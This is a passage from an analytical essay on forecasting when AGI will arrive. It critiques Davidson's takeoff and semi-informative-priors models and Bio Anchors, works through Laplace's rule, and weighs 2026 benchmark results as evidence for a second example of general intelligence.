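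### What the 2030 result depends on

Davidson's 2023 model, which Open Philanthropy published, extends Cotra's approach by letting AI systems contribute to AI research and attract more investment. Davidson's best guess was that a system that can do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as one that can readily do 20% of them.

Alexander writes that Crox reran the model with Epoch's growth figures and got 2030. For that rerun, described in *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox also lowered the effective computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

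Crox based the lower requirement on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model had six orders of magnitude between automating 1% and 100% of tasks. Crox placed the 2024 systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP and worked out how much further they had to go. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data, and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would substantially change the forecast.

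| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then prepared three scenarios by hand. In the central and conservative ones, he slowed the growth of computation because companies would eventually struggle to pay for larger runs. Full automation came in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one and 2035 in the conservative one. The headline date of 2030 is roughly their average.

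Correcting only the growth rates in Davidson's model gives a date of late 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires a guess about how close the AI systems of 2024 already were to full automation, so the rerun doesn't show that better growth rates alone would have made the model right.

### The untested requirement

We can observe the growth rates, but we are still guessing how much computation AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating this amount was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. She may have, but there is no agreed case of AGI whose training computation we could compare with her estimate.

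Some of Cotra's reasoning was weak, whatever the true number turns out to be. She assumed that human designs would be 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

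Grok 4 provides a limited test of the lifetime anchor. Its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the typical requirement under the lifetime anchor. The run did not produce an undisputed AGI, but this is only modest evidence against the anchor, because Cotra gave it only 5% weight and its range extended well above the typical figure. The run was about a hundred times too small for the short-horizon anchor.

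Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has also failed, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But the horizon in Bio Anchors is the amount of activity needed to judge a change during training, not the length of task a trained system can do. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text, and developers can score each prediction immediately. If such training helps produce systems that can work for hours, that is some evidence for the short horizon. Developers now also train models on longer tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the short predictions contributed.

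## Analogies and base rates from other hard research problems

Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so some forecasters instead ask how long people have taken to solve other hard problems. The simplest method is to compare AGI with one such problem. Moravec chose heavier-than-air flight in the 1976 passage where he expressed his "great confidence". Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane. Engineers then succeeded with rigid wings and propellers, without copying how birds flap.

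Kokotajlo developed the comparison in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, in reply to people who expect AGI to take a long time because the brain is so complicated, mysterious and efficient. Birds had the same qualities, and people built airplanes anyway. He thinks the intricacy of a natural example is almost no evidence that the problem is hard, because evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient designs even where a crude one would serve human purposes. In his account, flight depended heavily on the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and computation may play a similar part in AI.

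The essay removes one reason to expect a long wait for AGI, but it doesn't show that the wait will be short. Engines also weren't the only obstacle to flight. The Wright brothers had to learn how to control an aircraft, which they did with gliders before they added an engine.

### Fusion and other problems that nature solved first

Someone who expects AGI to take a long time can cite controlled nuclear fusion instead. The Sun is an existence proof for fusion, and physicists have been trying to build a reactor since about 1950. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, and there is still no fusion power plant.

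The Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, but a fusion reactor is far too small for this to work. Engineers have to find another method, and the Sun's example gives them little help. Flight was easier in this respect because a wing lifts an airplane much as it lifts a gliding bird.

Here are four problems with a natural example. The starting dates are rough, because people can disagree about when an effort became serious.

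| Problem | Natural example | Serious effort from | Result | Years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds | About 1800 | Success in 1903 | 100 |
| Making ammonia from nitrogen in the air | Soil bacteria | About 1900 | Laboratory success in 1909, factory in 1913 | 10 |
| Fusion power | The Sun | About 1950 | No power plant | 75 so far |
| Artificial photosynthesis (making fuel directly from sunlight) | Plants | About 1970 | Laboratory devices, but no large-scale fuel production | 55 so far |

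The result also depends on what counts as success. Physicists set off a fusion bomb in 1952, so fusion research succeeded quickly if the goal was to release the energy, but it remains unfinished if the goal is to generate electricity. AGI has the same problem because forecasters define it in many ways.

### Choosing analogies in hindsight

Flight is a popular comparison partly because it succeeded. We remember the Wright brothers, but many failed projects are forgotten or no longer seem like serious attempts. If we choose our examples from famous achievements, we will conclude that hard problems usually get solved, and in about the time those achievements took.

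In the table, the two successes took 110 years between them, or one success per 55 years of effort. Including the unfinished projects raises the total to 240 years, or one success per 120 years. Leaving out the unfinished projects therefore makes success look more than twice as frequent. Neither figure is a good estimate for AGI, because there are only four examples and they were chosen for having a natural model.

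Hindsight also affects which similarities seem important. We now know that an airplane doesn't need feathers or flapping wings. In 1850, people could reasonably have disagreed about that, just as people now disagree about which features of the brain an AGI will need. The comparison with flight can't settle the current disagreement, because to apply it we would first have to know which features of the brain are necessary.

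A better method is to choose a reference class before looking at how its cases turned out. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. It should include projects that failed or are unfinished.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The most thorough attempt to do this for AGI is by Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036. (His definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.)

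He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating whether the Sun will rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before. To apply it to AGI, we treat each year of research as a trial, which either succeeds or fails. Every trial has the same probability of success, p, but we don't know what p is. Laplace's rule treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The rest is a short calculation:

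1. If we knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n.
2. Averaging this over all the possible values of p gives 1/(n + 1).
3. In the same way, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).
4. After n failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is therefore 1/(n + 2) divided by 1/(n + 1), which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, AI researchers had failed 64 times by 2020, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/66, or about 1.5%.

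To get the chance that the next sixteen years all fail, we multiply the chances for each year:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

This is about 80%, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Why 20% is too high

Before any trials, n is zero and the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success. This implies that the researchers who met in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

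The rule's answers also depend on how we divide up the time. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% if each trial lasts a year, 99% if it lasts a month, and 83% if it lasts two years. The chance should be the same in all three cases, because the amount of research is the same.

Both problems come from the rule's optimistic starting point. Sixty-four failures have offset much of that optimism, but the 20% estimate still reflects some of it. Davidson therefore keeps the general method but changes the first-trial probability, his term for the chance of success one would have given the first year of research.

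Laplace's rule behaves as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the trials began. Davidson calls these virtual observations. He usually keeps the one virtual success but adds more virtual failures, so that the success is one of X virtual observations. The first-trial probability is then 1/X. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(X + n), and the chance of having no success at all in the first n trials is

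(X − 1)/(X − 1 + n)

This equals one half when n is X − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives even odds of success within 299 years, and about a 25% chance within the first hundred. These longer periods are easier to think about than the first year. Stating the assumption this way also makes the choice between counting in months and counting in years almost irrelevant.

Davidson's preferred value is 1/300. The chance of no AGI in the 64 years to 2020 is then 299/363, and the chance of none in the 80 years to 2036 is 299/379. If AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it still won't have arrived by 2036 is

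(299/379) ÷ (299/363) = 363/379

or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and ten years will remain. The same calculation then gives a 369/379 chance of another ten failures, so the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 2.6%.

Nearly all of this fall is due to the shorter time remaining. The chance for the following year hardly changes, from 1/364 to 1/370. But it is odd that the estimate fell, because AI systems became far more capable between 2020 and 2026. Under the rule, those years count as six failures, so the estimate would be the same 2.6% if AI research had made no progress since 2020.

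Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with what they know about AI systems. He says that someone who trusts that evidence should rely less on his result. Quoting 4% or 2.6% as a complete forecast therefore misuses the method.

### Do past failures justify pessimism?

People sometimes argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have been trying to build it for so long. The formula shows when this argument is strong. If the search started in 1956, the chance of AGI in the sixteen years after 2020 is 16/(X + 79).

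Suppose you initially gave AGI one chance in a thousand per year. You would expect it to take centuries, so 64 years without it would hardly surprise you. They would lower your estimate of the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years only from 1.6% to 1.5%. If you had instead started with one chance in two for the first year, as Laplace's rule does, the same 64 years would lower it from 94% to 20%.

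So the failures count strongly against people who expected quick success, but they give little reason for extreme pessimism. Davidson concludes that an estimate much below 5% has to come mostly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. It could also come from evidence his method leaves out, such as a specific reason to think present systems are very far from AGI.

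The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, the probability after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). When X is 100, a hundred failures would lower the probability to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A high v makes sense for someone who has seen many very similar projects and is confident about how hard they are. Nobody is in that position with AGI, so Davidson prefers a value between a half and one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, choosing a half instead of one lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

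### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Davidson looks for it in four reference classes. If a fraction q of the projects in a class succeed within n years, we can turn the formula around to find X:

X = 1 + n(1 − q)/q

For example, if a quarter of them succeed within 100 years, X is 301. The table shows the value of X that each class suggests, and the chance of AGI by 2036 if we used that value alone.

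| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
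| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

**Ambitious technologies.** Davidson lists eleven successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. This would suggest a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But he knows he chose the examples from fields that succeeded, and that AGI may be more ambitious than most of these efforts. He tries to allow for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300.

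We can use his formula to see how large this hindsight effect could be. Suppose a hundred projects began a century ago, each with a first-trial probability of 1/300. About 25 would have succeeded by now. A historian who listed only those successes would report a median time to success of 43 years, although the true median for all the projects is 299. The fourfold reduction from 1/76 to 1/300 is therefore not obviously excessive, but it is still a judgment, because nobody has a complete list of the failures.

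**Technologies people are trying to build now.** This reference class limits how high the first-trial probability can be, because a generous value for every ambitious project would lead us to expect too many transformative inventions. Davidson supposes that people are working on ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade. If all ten had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and already failed for 64 years, we would expect almost 0.6 successes in the next ten years, so 1/100 is about the highest value his assumptions allow. He puts little weight on the exact numbers.

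**Transformative technologies.** Some people find AGI implausible just because it would change work and society so much. Davidson estimates a base rate for such changes by assuming that history contains two comparable transformations and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformation of any kind, so the result is only an upper limit on its probability. Even that limit is unreliable, because there may have been no past development as important as AGI would be.

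**Mathematical conjectures.** The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures had stayed open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. It did not select the conjectures for difficulty. Davidson considers these the best data of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He combines the classes by judgment and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He says that all the arguments are fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

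### The reference-class problem

AGI belongs to all four of these classes and to many others, each with its own base rate, and there is no general rule for choosing among them. Better data can't solve this reference-class problem, because the class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, may be the least relevant.

Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested several other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions that seemed crazy, such as immortality, teleportation, predicting the future and flying to the Moon. Another was the time it took to get from the first idea of a technology to the technology itself, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would give.

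Flight shows how much the estimate can depend on the chosen start date. It took about a century from the first serious designs, around 1800, but more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks. If we treated these as the median times for two reference classes, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 9% using the shorter time and less than 1% using the longer.

The same choice arises for AI, because the estimate depends on when we start counting failures. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a skeptic might start in 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this early start would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%.

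Davidson answers that a year in the Bronze Age should count for less than a year in the twentieth century. He tries weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the estimate is about 3% instead of 0.2%. This is a good reply for ancient history, but it doesn't settle whether the right starting date is 1956 or 2000, when a computer about as fast as a brain first became available for a billion dollars. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, however, the later date only raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%.

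Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains Davidson's report, also finds that the conclusions depend very heavily on the choice of reference classes. It gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his probability of AGI by 2036. His first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

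A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that other technologies belong to the same reference classes as AGI, including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If the method works, it should apply to them too. Davidson meant his class of technologies under development to address this problem. He can also reply that the effort going into AI has grown unusually fast, which matters when trials are measured in something other than years.

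### Counting researchers or computation

In a second version, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, because a year in which ten people work on AI shouldn't count the same as a year in which ten thousand do. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires, and because the same amount of extra research usually achieves less as a field matures.

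He has no direct data on how often such a trial succeeds, so he works it out from the calendar-year version. Research in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he says, the two versions should agree. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, and he assumes the number of researchers grew at the same rate.

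At 11%, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40 further years of opportunity. With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40)

or about 8%, twice the calendar-year estimate. The past failures count for more, but the extra opportunities matter more still. If AI research grew at only 3% a year, the same method would give 3.2%.

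In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. To find the chance that a trial succeeds, Davidson has to compare increases in computation with increases in research. Like Cotra, he relies on the 44-fold improvement in image-recognition algorithms over seven years. The computation needed halved about five and a half times in that period, and he estimates that the total number of researcher-years doubled once. So he treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research.

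The result depends on how large training runs become. In 2020 the largest was GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The chance of AGI by then would be 7% if spending on the largest run rose to $100 million, and 13% if it rose to $100 billion.

His lower assumption implies a run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036. Grok 4's training run nearly reached that level in 2025, eleven years earlier. On this definition, developers completed in about five years the trials that his lower assumption spread over almost sixteen. Since those trials did not produce an undisputed AGI, they count as failures under the rule. Fast growth therefore raises the estimate when it is forecast, but lowers it once the trials have been run without success.

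Davidson's central estimate for the computation version is 15%, because he also includes some biological comparisons. One of these comparisons assumes that AGI was impossible until developers could use as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks, about 10^21 FLOP. Most of the failures since 1956 are then uninformative, and ignoring them raises the estimate. Other comparisons use the same lifetime and evolution figures as Bio Anchors, so any agreement between the two forecasts comes partly from these shared inputs. Davidson admits that the biological comparisons depart somewhat from the spirit of the report.

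| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(The computation row already gives half its weight to a late start in the central and high columns, so the last step changes it less.)

### The combined estimate

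Davidson combines the versions in his central estimate, giving 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts for the fact that AGI had not been developed by 2020, which shifts weight from versions that made AGI by then more likely to those that made it less likely.

The final estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More skeptical inputs (a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and no weight on computation) give 1% by 2036. More optimistic inputs (a first-trial probability of 1/100 and most of the weight on a start in 2000) give 18% by 2036. The range from 1% to 18% covers the inputs he finds plausible and is not a confidence interval.

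Allowing for impossibility creates another problem for Laplace's original rule. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives the example of someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that, by 2020, the lack of AGI would have moved more than 90% of the weight to impossibility. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be under 2%. It would be strange to be nearly certain that AGI is impossible after only 64 years of trying. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises only from 20% to 23%.

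Davidson also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if AGI does not arrive before the end of 2025. The lower figure is the appropriate starting point for anyone who thinks AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader called the model worthless. He argued that the chance of success can't be the same in every trial, because the first attempts at any invention have almost no chance. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. Once people understood electricity and had the right materials, success became nearly inevitable. He also argued that there is no clear "first trial", and that the chance of success in a first trial can't be used to estimate the chance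 in later ones.

Another commenter replied that much invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of materials for a light bulb filament, and each test was a bit like a lottery ticket. The critic answered that Edison's tests came at the end of a much longer effort. Others had been making electric lamps since the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came about forty years before his. A constant chance of success might describe those few years of testing, but not the whole effort.

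The critic is right that AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 1970, and Davidson agrees. To see how much this matters, he tried a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as good vision, language and planning. Each has its own first-trial probability, and AGI arrives only when all of them are complete. This makes success in the first few years extremely unlikely.

He then chose the inputs so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stayed at about 25%. The estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because the hundred-year total is fixed, so probability removed from the early years moves to later in the century. He also tried a model in which the steps must happen in order, and after about fifty years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

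The phrase "first-trial probability" is misleading, but the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's chances in 1956. We can replace the phrase with a claim about the first century of research, which has a clear meaning.

This reply doesn't deal with the rest of the objection. If inventions become likely only once certain prerequisites are in place, the most useful evidence is whether those prerequisites are in place now. Davidson's method excludes that evidence. Even the model with many achievements assumes only that at least one is still missing in 2020. If we knew that dozens were missing, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be much lower than 6.9%, and if only an easy one remained, it would be much higher. The method also can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070, because it spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials.

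Davidson thinks any other reasonable model with similar assumptions would change his estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this isn't conclusive. The argument would fail for someone with good evidence that AI research was about to cross a threshold.

### What a single probability leaves out

Hanson (2020) opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them. Davidson's report lists its four main inputs in the summary, but some important choices appear only much later, such as how he converts a year of research into an amount of computation.

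Another academic reviewer thought that 7%, the draft's central estimate, was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but would not bet money on it. The reviewer mainly objected to using a single number at all. You might give heads a probability of one half both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin you know nothing about, but you would be much less sure of the second estimate. A single probability for AGI likewise doesn't show how sure the estimate is. The reviewer also expected that ten smart people would think of relevant factors the report had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war over a breakthrough.

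Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out factors nobody has thought of, and said readers should treat it as one perspective among several. He defended the single number as the simplest starting point, and as appropriate for people who choose whatever has the best average outcome, but he also gave an example in which the difference matters.

Suppose you must decide whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 points if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 point either way. You have five forecasts that seem equally good, and only one says AGI is near. On average, investing is worth 3/5 of a point, so not investing is better by that measure. But investing is better if you want to limit how much you could regret your choice, because the most you can lose by investing is 1 point, whereas you could lose 2 by not investing. You can't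 see this from the average of the five forecasts, because it doesn't show that one of them disagrees with the rest.

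## Whether today's AI systems count as a second example

Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. By late 2026 they could do a great deal. If one of them were a second example of general intelligence, forecasters would no longer have to reason from the human mind alone.

A second example must be as general as the human mind and independent of it. A copy of the first example wouldn't help estimate the search, just as someone who photocopies a winning lottery ticket still doesn't know how many tickets the lottery sold.

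### What the best systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that tests how well a player copes with something unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without preparation, and no leading AI model scored even 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

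ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The model's weights were the same in both setups, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is the score to use for comparing models from different companies. With that harness, Astra had to decide what to write down for later. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions.

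Both figures depend on how many actions the AI took, as well as on what it solved. For each level, the scoring formula divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where a human takes 10 gets 1%, and an AI that uses fewer actions than the human gets no bonus. If all levels counted equally, a score of 62.7% could mean either that Astra matched the human standard on 62.7% of levels and failed the rest, or that it finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human each time.

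With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to find that median, and had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

AI scores in mathematics have jumped similarly. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best system scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for Astra. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43.

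The research organization METR measures an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell whether the newest systems have a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

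OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, which puzzle games and mathematics problems cover poorly. OpenAI has its own test of professional work, GDPval, but had not published a GDPval result for Astra by October 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### Where they fall short

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games test only a small part of that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while ordinary work often has neither.

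High scores can also come from practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. It improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one of those games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Ning thinks this fits training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. These reports include no comparable check for Astra, so its result could partly come from the same kind of practice.

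Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

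**Learning from few examples.** Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child who heard 30,000 words a day for fifteen years would hear about 160 million. The model therefore used tens of thousands of times as much language, and Sutskever thinks a fifteen-year-old understands what they know more deeply than a model does. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, however, show that a model can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person needs, though only after enormous training. People also start the game with years of experience, so the results compare how quickly each learns a new game but not how much learning each needed beforehand.

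**Learning after deployment.** A language model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, counts this among the main reasons present systems can't replace an employee. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), he compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in front of it to working memory. Patel notes that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per training token, but keeps about 320 kilobytes per token of its current input, some 35 million times as much.

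A system can make up for this by keeping notes or saving its reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported 38.3% with settings that kept the reasoning and summarized older material. A reader quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the whole system needs to keep learning, but the language model inside it doesn't. That may be right, but whether notes can replace years of experience in a job is a much harder question than whether they help in a puzzle game.

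**Reliability.** METR's headline figure is based on a 50% success rate. At that rate, a project that needed ten such tasks in a row, with nobody correcting the failures, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Sutskever gives the everyday example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Systems have improved since he said this, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 still produced research that the original researchers rejected.

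Today's AI systems are far more general than earlier chess programs and image classifiers. They still don't clearly pass the first test, because the evidence is strongest for tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to score.

### Found afresh or copied from the record?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, nearly all of it written by people. The text contains explanations, arguments, computer programs and corrected mistakes, so the model has a record of human thinking to imitate. Its network is also loosely modeled on neurons. The system is therefore partly a copy of human intelligence, the first example, and its success may be better evidence that intelligence can be copied from records than that it can be found independently.

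Building a general intelligence is weaker evidence that workable designs are common if the engineers could imitate human records, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think it equally likely that workable designs are common or rare, and that an independent search would have a 50% chance of success if they are common and 1% if they are rare. If the search succeeds, your confidence that they are common should rise from 50% to 98%. If imitating human records raises the chance of success to 25% when workable designs are rare, and leaves it at 50% when they are common, success should raise your confidence only to 67%.

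There is some direct evidence that current systems needed the record. In the 2010s, Karpathy worked on an OpenAI project to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. But pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so the agent got too few rewards to learn. Developers now build such agents successfully by starting with a pretrained language model. Karpathy told Patel that the earlier attempt came far too soon.

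The copying isn't complete, however. Nobody took the Transformer's design from a brain, and gradient descent is very different from natural selection. After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a model can discover solutions that nobody wrote down. Sutskever said in 2025, based on what he had read online, that companies were already using more computation for this stage than for pretraining. As more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, it becomes a more independent example.

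Some systems are much more independent but aren't general. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only seven million parameters that did well on ARC's puzzles without pretraining. They learned nothing from books or websites, but they can't hold a conversation or write a program. No system yet is both as general as Astra and as independent as these small networks.

Independence matters less than it may seem for forecasting when engineers will build AGI, because engineers can use the human record in their search. If imitation is enough, that search will be short even if workable designs are rare. Independence matters if we want to know how hard general intelligence is to find from scratch, or what engineers would face if the record is not enough. The record is also limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public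 text between 2026 and 2032.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. A neural network starts with none of this. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network a starting point for learning other things. He thinks developers are making ghosts, which imitate what people have written, rather than animals. He suggests in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that ghosts may relate to animals as planes do to birds.

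Patel objected that evolution produced a way of learning compact enough to fit in the genome, whereas pretraining fills a network with knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining also produces a way of learning. While a network learns facts, it develops internal procedures for recognizing and continuing patterns, which let it learn from examples in its input. He thinks the knowledge may even be a handicap, because models rely on it too much and do poorly on things unlike anything online. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

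Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, thinks the whole approach is a dead end. Podfriend carries Patel's summary of his argument, made after Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* in September 2025:

1. Language models can't learn on the job.
2. Making them larger won't change this, so AI needs a new architecture that keeps learning.
3. A system with that architecture won't need a separate training phase, because it will learn from experience as animals do.
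4. It will make language models obsolete.

Many language-model researchers admire Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. They assume that language models are a good example of these general methods. Sutton disagrees, because the models depend on a finite supply of text written by people.

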